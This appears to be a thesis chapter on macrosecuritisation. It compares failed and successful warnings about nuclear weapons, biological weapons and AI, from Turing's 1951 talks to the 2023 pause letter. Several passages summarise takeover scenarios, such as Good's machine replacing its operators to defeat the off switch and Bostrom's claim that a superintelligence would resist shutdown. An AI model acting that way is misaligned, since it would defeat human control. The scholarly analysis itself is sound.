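In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent a report to the War Department. They argued that the United States could not keep its nuclear monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make later international control much harder. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place instead. According to Inkstick Media's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government*, a movement for world control of nuclear energy had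 begun before the first test in July 1945, and its supporters imagined a world state as the only owner of nuclear weapons.

These warnings were mostly about the future. Deudney (2024) writes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for civilisation and that a large one might even make humanity extinct. That describes a war fought with the arsenals of later decades. In mid-1946 the United States had about nine bombs, enough to destroy several cities but not civilisation. An official could accept everything the physicists said about the existing bomb and still doubt that it threatened humanity's survival.

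### A plan to take the bomb away from nations

After Hiroshima, the warnings reached governments. In November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union agreed the next month. In January 1946, the General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons.

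The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare a policy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the committee's consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) in March 1946.

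The consultants first rejected the obvious solution, which was to let each country run its own atomic industry and send inspectors to check for bombs. The same uranium and much of the same machinery can be used in a power station or a weapon. Inspectors would therefore have to judge the intentions of people doing legal work, and a country that later decided to build a bomb would already have most of what it needed.

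*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking the dangerous parts of the atomic industry out of national hands. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, keep surveying for new ones, and study ways to extract the metals from poorer ores. The Authority would also run the plants that made bomb material, while nations could do the safer work under licence. Any private uranium mine would then be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. If a government seized one of the Authority's plants, everyone would know at once and have time to respond.

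This was an extraordinary measure by any standard in the literature, because it called for sovereign states, including the only one with the bomb, to hand an entire industry to a body that none of them controlled.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but added swift punishment for countries that broke the rules, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. On 14 June 1946, he told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", a line that Lewis-Jones uses as an epigraph. The speech was a clear macrosecuritising move, in which a government with standing addressed an audience that included every great power.

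Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later, proposing a treaty that would first ban making or using atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months. Arrangements for control could follow, and the veto would stay.

Both governments said that they wanted to abolish the bomb, but each proposed an order of steps that would leave the other vulnerable first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own research before the United States gave up its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs.

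Neither government behaved as though it expected success. The United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, and on 1 August Truman signed a law that stopped the country from sharing atomic secrets, even with Britain. Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a Soviet bomb. The UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

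The answer to the first four of the six questions is yes, although the claim about survival depended on bombs that did not yet exist. The move failed on the fifth question, acceptance. The Soviet Union accepted that atomic weapons were dangerous but rejected the remedy, and the United States accepted the remedy only on terms that let it keep its own arsenal for the time being. The answer to the sixth question is also no, because the states did reorder their policies, but towards an arms race.

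Sears's conditions fit this outcome. The distribution of power was unstable because the American monopoly was bound to end. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1946 Soviet officials saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

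In the United States, the scientists had the public's attention but less influence over policy than they had hoped. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb. A president who believed Groves had little reason to trade away the American monopoly quickly. In the Soviet Union, scientists could not campaign in public.

The leaders' beliefs may have mattered most. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, describes Truman as only half persuaded of the case for international control, while Stalin seems never to have considered it. If that is right, the penalties in Baruch's plan, which critics have often blamed for its failure, probably made little difference, because Stalin would have rejected a gentler plan too.

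### A warning repeated since 1947

Some of the Chicago scientists founded a magazine in 1945, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1947 it printed the first Doomsday Clock on its cover, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, later said she chose this setting because it looked good. After the Soviet atomic test in 1949, the editor moved the hands to three minutes to midnight, and the clock became an ongoing judgement on the state of the world.

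Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, calls the Doomsday Clock a powerful symbol of the attempt to securitise the nuclear threat on humanity's behalf. The Clock clearly presents a threat to humanity's survival, but it is less clear whether it meets the other criteria for a securitising move. The image itself proposes no measures. The statements published with it do, but their proposals change from year to year and often amount to ordinary diplomacy. Physicists have the standing to issue such a warning, but their audience is whoever reads the news.

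The clock's hands also tend to follow political events. They stood furthest from midnight in 1991, at seventeen minutes, after the Cold War ended and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to cut their long-range weapons. They did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was over before the editor could react. The clock may have kept public concern alive and so helped make such treaties possible, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of the peace movement's other work.

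The Doomsday Clock has also come to cover more dangers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Deny, delay, downplay* (2026), a newsletter whose main headline was about governments hiding intelligence on climate change, gave the time as 85 seconds to midnight. Adding dangers makes the clock a fuller summary of the world's troubles but a less precise demand. If midnight is near because of missiles, carbon dioxide and several other things, a government can't tell which single action would move the hands back. And a reader who has heard for almost eighty years that midnight is minutes away may reasonably conclude that the danger is less immediate than the clock suggests.

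### How the bomb became hard to give up

By the time most people recognised how dangerous nuclear weapons were, the great powers had come to depend on them. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* treats this as an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. When a technology is new, people can change course easily, but they disagree about how much harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, they have built so much around the technology that changing course is hard.

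In 1946 there was little to dismantle, but by the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and their alliances rested on promises to use them. Laboratories, towns and whole branches of the armed forces depended on the weapons. American and Soviet leaders no longer needed Groves's optimism to reject disarmament, because they could point to each other's missiles.

The article also explains why nuclear weapons remained after that. Many people believe that nuclear deterrence, the threat to answer an attack with nuclear weapons, makes major wars rarer. If so, it replaces a frequent, serious problem with a rare and far worse one. Rare disasters tend to get less attention than they deserve, which the article calls a "tragedy of the uncommons".

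If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), a president serving four years would face a risk of about 4 per cent. That might seem acceptable if it prevented other wars. Over a century at the same yearly rate, the risk would be about 63 per cent. If each president accepted the risk for the same reason, the country would probably end up in a nuclear war, even though none of them thought it likely.

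Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because the people alive now and soon after get most of the benefit, while much of the expected cost falls on people in the distant future, who have no vote. Selfishness only partly explains why people neglect the risk. In surveys, Americans and Russians give nuclear war a surprisingly high probability, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues suggested in 1986 that people saw it as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about, while unemployment and inflation were immediate problems.

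Lock-in is a matter of degree. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But South Africa was a small nuclear power whose government was about to change, and the cuts left the United States and Russia still able to destroy each other. The argument also depends on deterrence being useful in the short run but certain to fail in the long run. A critic who doubts that deterrence ever prevented a war will see less a trade between generations than a mistake.

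### Germ weapons, 1968 to 1972

The United States also had biological weapons from the Second World War onwards, along with laboratories, a production plant and officers who wanted to keep the weapons, but it gave them up after about 25 years.

Scientists again supplied many of the warnings. In 1967 about 5,000 petitioned President Lyndon Johnson to review American policy on chemical and biological weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, one of the organisers, argued that germ weapons would do little for American security and could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. In 1969 a group of experts convened by the UN Secretary-General reported that nobody could confine the effects of such weapons in space or time. The geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg told the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1970 that genetic engineering might produce agents that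 no defence could stop.

In 1968, Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Separating them made agreement easier because armies had used poison gas and many still valued it, while few officers had much confidence in biological weapons.

An accident added to the pressure in the United States in March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but the deaths drew attention to the whole programme.

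President Richard Nixon ordered a review, and on 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He spoke of global epidemics and harm to future generations, and said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", language that would fit easily into a speech by one of the atomic scientists.

The review had more to do with military usefulness. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the army that releases them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, favoured giving it up. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter any germ attack. William Safire, then a speechwriter, recalled Nixon saying that if somebody used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". A treaty would require the country to give up a weapon it didn't expect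 to use, and might keep states that could not afford nuclear bombs from acquiring a cheap alternative.

The Soviet Union dropped its insistence on a combined treaty in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, and in its preamble the signatories say they are acting "for the sake of all mankind".

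The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate and no organisation to run it. It doesn't forbid research, and laboratories may keep dangerous germs to develop vaccines. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had explained in 1946 why a promise not to make weapons would not be enough for atomic energy.

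The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical business, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people on weapons work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military cause only in 1992. Belfield describes the programme as the largest in history and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons, and asks whether Sears should have counted the convention as a success at all.

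### Mankind or the national interest?

The six questions give the following results for the plan of 1946, the clock and the biological weapons treaty.

| Question | Control of atomic energy | Doomsday Clock | Ban on biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat to survival? | Yes, mainly from future arsenals | Yes | Sometimes, though more often to health and security |
| 2. Humanity as referent object? | Yes | Yes | Yes in public, with national reasons in private |
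| 3. Extraordinary measures and a way out? | Yes | In some years | Partly: a complete ban, but no inspection |
| 4. Standing, and an audience able to grant the measures? | Yes | Standing, but a mostly public audience | Yes |
| 5. Acceptance? | Conditional in Washington, refused in Moscow | Wide attention, no formal acceptance | Yes in Washington, on paper in Moscow |
| 6. Reordered policies and sufficient action? | No | No | The United States disarmed, the Soviet Union did the opposite |

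Nixon thought that giving up germ weapons served both the safety of humanity and the strength of the nation, so his decision is weak evidence for humanity securitisation. A stronger case would be a great power that gave up a weapon it still thought useful. Nixon kept the nuclear arsenal, which could kill far more people, and relied on it to make the renunciation safe.

The public language still mattered. Nixon could have ended the programme quietly to save money, but announcing the decision as a duty to mankind made it harder to reverse and gave Britain's treaty proposal the support of a superpower. More than 180 states have since joined the convention, and governments that keep biological weapons have to hide them. The convention therefore has some value, although it did not protect anyone from Biopreparat while that programme lasted.

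Sears's three conditions also fit the American decision. The two superpowers were approaching nuclear parity and had just opened talks on limiting their missiles. Germ weapons had few powerful defenders in Washington, while Meselson knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard. Nixon himself thought the weapons were useless. But because all three conditions favoured agreement in this case and worked against it in 1946, these two cases alone can't show which condition explains the different outcomes, or whether the explanation is some other difference, an obvious candidate being the weapons' military usefulness.

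The Soviet programme is a bigger problem. The balance of power looked much the same from Moscow, yet the Soviet leadership signed the treaty and broke it. Sears could plausibly reply that domestic interests and beliefs were different there, but then a treaty signed by all the great powers does not prove that they agreed about the threat.

Belfield suggests the control of anti-ballistic missiles as another case of cooperation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. Both stayed vulnerable, so neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. Both governments had sound national reasons to want this, including the cost of the defences. Like the biological weapons treaty, the agreement reduced a danger to humanity without requiring either government to put humanity's interests above its own.

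### Ideas of time and attachment to deterrence

Uchaev and Kvartalnov think the usual explanations of such failures are too ad hoc, and look for a cause in the way policy makers imagine time. Modern states plan as if they will last indefinitely. Someone who warns that humanity's time may run out challenges this assumption, and often implies that the system of sovereign states can't be trusted to handle the danger. Officials inside that system therefore tend to treat the danger as something to live with for ever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this pattern in the debates on atomic energy in the 1940s and in climate negotiations between 1987 and 1992.

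The theory explains the demands in each case well. States adopted the biological weapons treaty, which left their sovereignty almost untouched, whereas the 1946 plan to put an authority above the state failed. The theory is less convincing about the quarrel between Baruch and Gromyko. The American government itself proposed the authority, and the dispute was largely about vetoes and who would disarm first. Either side could refuse the other's terms without believing that humanity could live with the bomb forever. The theory seems better at explaining how officials came to accept the weapon after the talks failed.

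Lewis-Jones emphasises states' attachment to deterrence. Besides physical safety, states want a stable sense of who they are, which scholars call *ontological security*. A nuclear power that has built its self-image and alliances around the bomb may experience disarmament as a threat, even if the bomb endangers its own population. Its leaders then treat a challenge to the country's standing as a threat to its existence, and neglect the physical danger of nuclear war.

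Attachment to the bomb cannot explain why the Baruch Plan failed. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb, and the United States had owned one for less than a year. Attachment is more useful for explaining why the weapons remained decades later, when both it and lock-in favoured keeping them. It also helps explain the biological case, since no country had made germ weapons part of its public identity, and Nixon could renounce them without making the United States look like a lesser power.

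Lewis-Jones also argues that existential security can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security, whereas Sears usually presents the two as competitors. The American decision of 1969 supports Lewis-Jones, because the national security argument helped the humanitarian one succeed. However, an agreement reached this way may last only as long as the national security argument does, and only in the countries where it holds.

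Suspicion of the United States explains the secret Soviet programme better than attachment to deterrence does. A hidden weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and it adds nothing to a country's public image. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed all along that the Americans were cheating too. With no inspectors on either side, the treaty gave them no way to find out they were wrong.

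## Scientists' warnings about intelligent machines, 1951 to 2022

The first people to warn about intelligent machines did so before any existed. In 1951 the world had only a few electronic computers, which filled whole rooms and often broke down. By contrast, the physicists who warned about the atomic bomb had helped to build it, and Meselson warned about germ weapons that the army already had in storage.

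### Turing on the radio

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the computer in the 1930s, gave two radio talks about thinking machines in 1951. He presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the talk's conclusion in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI: once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control.

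*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's other talk, in which he said that even if people stayed in charge, perhaps by cutting the power at crucial moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He thought this would almost certainly happen within a thousand years, if it happened at all.

Turing was speaking about all of humanity, but he warned of humiliation and loss of control rather than death. He addressed a general radio audience and called for no action. His talks were therefore a bare warning, like the invented professor's, but milder, because the professor mentioned extinction.

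### Wiener and machines that act too fast

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, tried much harder to be heard. He had coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he wrote that after his wartime military research he decided to move to "a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new machines. A few years after his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, Time's *Science* called him a prophet to whom "hardheaded businessmen" listened. He also wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, in 1949, but that letter was about unemployment.

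Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, made a broader argument, starting from a checkers program. After ten to twenty hours of practice, the program could beat its programmer with unforeseen tactics. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did. But he argued that it works faster than they can follow, so they may understand it only after the damage is done, and an off switch is little help if they don't know when to use it. He therefore wanted people to be sure, before starting a machine they could not interrupt, that its purpose was what they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

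Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. He thought armies might well use learning machines to decide when to launch. Fighting enough real nuclear wars to train these machines would probably wipe out humanity, so armies would have to train them on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's interests, "even that of national survival".

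Wiener anticipated much of what AI researchers now worry about, but his argument makes a poor securitising move. He referred to both mankind and "our country" without choosing one as the thing to protect. He asked scientists to use their imagination and to make sure their understanding of machines kept up with the machines' performance, which was good advice but not an emergency measure. He first gave the paper as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which had no power over armies or companies.

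### Good and the machine that would save us

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described in a 1965 paper how machines might improve themselves. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes Good's conclusion that people would never have to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Others who quote the passage often leave out this condition, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* does, which makes the warning read as promotion.

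Good's paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." This is almost the opposite of a warning, because it implies that humanity needs the machine to survive and that the danger lies in not having it soon enough. But James Barrat, who wrote a book about the dangers of AI, found a later note, from 1998, in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

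Good (1962) came closer to proposing a political measure in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, "under the control of the United Nations", because rival machines might come into conflict. This resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for atomic energy, but Good gave it a single sentence in a cheerful essay. He also imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to merge, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In 1970, according to Muehlhauser, Good proposed an association to study the implications and the safeguards. He also explained that turning off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend who should operate it and later replace them with robots.

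Good's 1965 paper grew out of talks at a conference in Los Angeles and a meeting of electrical engineers, according to his note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. These audiences could judge the argument better than any minister, but they had no authority to put a machine under United Nations control.

### Joy's call to give up knowledge

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was the only one of the four to make an extraordinary demand. In 1998 he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue that people would soon merge with robots. He published the resulting worries in *Wired* magazine as *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, enough to make intelligent robots possible, and feared that his own work might help to replace the human species.

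Joy grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of molecules, because all three could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought small groups would be able to cause disasters with these technologies using knowledge alone, without the rare materials or large factories that nuclear weapons require.

He considered and rejected defensive shields and escape into space. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", he wrote, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the search for certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check laboratories and computer networks, and scientists would take an oath and report violations.

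Joy described the Baruch Plan as a lost opportunity and called the American renunciation of biological weapons a "shining example". He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale". But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add some. Nixon had also given up a weapon he considered useless, whereas Joy was asking companies to give up products he expected to be enormously profitable.

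Joy's article was widely read, and Dixon called him the "front man" on the issue in *Manifest Technology*. Most of the debate that followed was about the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had studied these questions before him.

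Joy's warning passes the first three of the six questions but fails the fourth. He had some standing as an eminent engineer, although he admitted to being a generalist on these subjects. He was writing for the readers of a technology magazine, and no government had to respond to him. Before the article came out, he had raised many of the same issues at two events of the Aspen Institute, which hosts policy discussions, and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up.

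### Why the warnings remained isolated

The early warnings were ignored partly because the machines of the time could do little. Good had guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, but none did, and the British and American governments cut funding for AI in the 1970s after researchers had promised too much. An official who ignored Wiener's warning in 1960 could have gone decades without seeing any reason to regret it.

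AI was connected to national security as a useful technology, not a threat. From the early 1960s the US Defense Department paid for much of the leading American research. Anyone warning that machines might escape control would have had to persuade the department to worry about research it was funding, when the immediate problem was getting the machines to produce impressive results.

The warnings also had few connections to each other. Turing and Wiener both referred to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. Good's 1962 essay begins with Turing's article on whether computers can think, rather than his radio talks. Joy relied mainly on Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, and on a passage that turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. One exception was the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who quoted Good at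 length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* in 1993.

Muehlhauser also quotes a writer named Cade, who appealed to national interest rather than to humanity in 1966. Cade wrote that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would soon dominate the world, so somebody was bound to build one. Governments do not seem to have acted on that argument at the time either, so the appeal to humanity may not explain why the other warnings failed. When a technology looks remote, a warning addressed to a nation can get as little response as one addressed to humanity.

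### From *Superintelligence* to Asilomar

By 2014 computers could recognise faces and speech well enough for companies to spend heavily on the technology, and Google had just bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, published that summer, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much cleverer than people would have reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, whatever its final goal, so humanity could die out even if the machine had no hostility towards people. He wanted researchers to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built it.

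Famous people took up the subject, and Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I* collects some of their statements. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Earlier that year Hawking had written an article on the danger with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Three of the four advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, according to CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk*.

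Turing and Wiener had spoken for themselves, but later warnings also came from institutes with staff, donors and conferences. Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 it released an open letter on research priorities for AI, which thousands of people eventually signed, including many leading AI researchers. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, as Transcend reports.

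The letter's signatories wrote that AI had great potential benefits and that researchers should work on avoiding the pitfalls. They did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down. GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a sceptical column from the same month, nevertheless described a recent statement by "leading thinkers and executives", presumably this letter, as a call to slow down and guard against machines that would no longer need us. Hawking's and Musk's earlier warnings had apparently led people to read a request for research as a warning of apocalypse.

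The institute published another open letter that July, on weapons that choose their own targets. This time the signatories asked for an extraordinary measure, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. But they were worried about an arms race, assassinations and terrorism, not about human extinction. The institute's supporters had asked for more research, not a ban, where human survival might be at stake.

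In January 2017 the institute brought researchers and executives to Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for genetic engineering, after voluntarily pausing some of their experiments. The AI researchers agreed on 23 principles but did not pause any of their work. They agreed that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and that systems able to improve themselves should be under strict controls. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 2018.

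Some individuals went further. In July 2017 Musk told American state governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". The governors had real power, but Musk asked them for a regulator that would begin by learning about the technology, which Corry would call riskification. Hawking told *The Times* in March 2017 that controlling new technological threats might require some form of world government, but immediately added that such a government might become a tyranny.

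| Warning | 1. Threat to survival? | 2. Humanity as referent object? | 3. Extraordinary measures and a way out? | 4. Standing, and an audience able to grant them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | No, loss of control | Yes | No | Standing only |
| Wiener, 1960 | In places | Sometimes the nation | No | Standing only |
| Good, 1965 | Yes, but the machine is the remedy | Yes | No, build it early | Standing only |
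| Joy, 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some standing, wrong audience |
| Letter on research, 2015 | Not in the letter | Yes | No | Standing, audience of researchers and funders |
| Letter on weapons, 2015 | No | Yes | Yes, a ban | Yes, if governments were the intended audience |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Yes, among other concerns | Yes | Partly | Standing, audience mainly of researchers |
| Musk to the governors, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No, a regulator | Yes, for state laws |

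None of these warnings passes on all four questions. The speakers had become more famous and better organised since 2000, but the best-known of them asked for less drastic measures than Joy had. This may have been sensible, because a researcher who wants colleagues to take a danger seriously will probably do better with a grant programme than with a demand that they stop working.

Experts also disagreed in public. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In Floyd's terms, Ng was arguably a functional actor, in this case an expert who disputed the warning. Some who accepted the warning chose a remedy closer to Good's than to Joy's. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI to build advanced AI for the benefit of humanity.

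### Sears's reading

In his dissertation abstract, included in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears dates the AI case from 2014 "to present" and treats the warnings as an attempt at macrosecuritisation that had not succeeded. He explains this outcome by the same three conditions he uses for atomic energy and germ weapons: the balance of power, domestic actors and leaders' beliefs.

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and by then several governments were writing national AI strategies. China was catching up with the United States, and neither government wanted to fall behind in a technology that its companies and armed forces valued. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This was securitisation through practice, the term *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* uses when officials handle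 an issue as a threat, whatever they say in speeches.

For the earlier years, though, disbelief explains the outcome at least as well as rivalry does. In 2016 Barack Obama told *Wired* that he had instructed his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry instead about hostile actors breaking into computer systems. He set aside the danger to humanity because he thought it was remote, not because he feared China more. Sears can count this under leaders' beliefs, but the failure differs from that of 1946, when both governments accepted that the bomb was dangerous but could not agree on what to do about it.

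Sears defended the dissertation in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Lecavalier (2023), a tribute in the journal *Global Policy*. He died on 16 March 2023, days before the first of that year's well-known public warnings about AI, so the verdict of failure covers only the years when few governments had reason to think the technology was close. *Nathan Sears* describes another paper he had been planning, on a "superintelligence" scenario and a "doomsday machine" scenario. "Doomsday machine" is a Cold War term for a device that would launch nuclear retaliation automatically, which suggests that the paper would have covered Wiener's concerns about war as well as Bostrom's concerns about superintelligence.

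### Why start in 2014?

A critic could call the 2014 date arbitrary, since nobody announced the start of a macrosecuritisation that year and the central argument was not new. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, had already warned that AI could be deadly without being malicious, because machines might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. If a macrosecuritisation begins with a proposal for extraordinary measures, Joy is a better starting point than Bostrom. Butler is an even earlier one, having declared in 1863 that people should destroy "every machine of every sort", though he was writing at least partly as a satirist.

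Someone looking back can arrange almost any set of remarks into a campaign. Muehlhauser found a line of development from Butler to Vinge, which helps show how the ideas grew, but most of the people on the timeline were not acting together.

Asking whether the speakers connected their warnings at the time is one way to limit the analyst's freedom. From 2014 they plainly did. Musk recommended Bostrom's book, Hawking wrote with Russell and Tegmark, and all of them signed the same letter from an institute that Tegmark had helped to found and Musk then funded. Turing, Wiener, Good and Joy did nothing comparable. This makes 2014 a reasonable start date for an organised effort, though the warnings began earlier. Coordination alone does not make that effort a macrosecuritising move, and on the six questions it fell short, unless one combines the existential claim from one statement with the ban from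 another.

The choice of start date also affects how well Sears's explanation appears to work. A study that starts in 2014 covers only years in which China was challenging American power, so it cannot show whether the warnings would have done better without that rivalry. Joy's article from 2000 would be a useful comparison because the United States had no serious rival then, and Joy observed that no enemy was driving the research as Germany had driven the Manhattan Project. His proposal still failed, but this is only weak evidence against Sears. No great power seems to have considered the proposal, so the case hardly tests whether rivalry stops governments from agreeing to such proposals.

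## The extinction statement and the pause letter of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model on the market, on 14 March 2023. Millions of people had already tried ChatGPT, so officials could no longer dismiss warnings about AI on the grounds that the technology hardly existed. Over the next eleven weeks, scientists and executives issued two famous warnings. In a March letter, they called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, though they were vague about the danger. In May they signed a statement warning of human extinction, without proposing any particular measure to prevent it.

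### A pause of at least six months

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every major developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not arrange a pause quickly. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Musk, Russell, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* president Rachel Bronson, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

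The signatories described the danger by asking whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate every job, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. The talk of replacement comes close to a claim about survival, but the letter does not use the word "extinction", and someone worried only about jobs could have signed it in good conscience. Its references are just as mixed, and include both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the biases and costs of language models. Those researchers publicly objected to the letter within days because they thought talk of future minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing. The answer to the first of the six questions is therefore only a hesitant yes, although humanity is clearly the referent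 object.

In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff presented the pause as a modest request that concerned a handful of companies and would not affect existing products or most research. But governments rarely forbid an industry to improve its main product. A compulsory moratorium would have needed new laws or emergency powers, which Floyd treats as the mark of an exceptional measure in a democracy. The signatories said society had already paused human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous. The staff added the 1975 Asilomar meeting as a precedent, though the biologists there had far less money at stake. The other demands were mostly ordinary policy, such as a regulator, audits, liability for harm and the tracking of large stocks of computing power.

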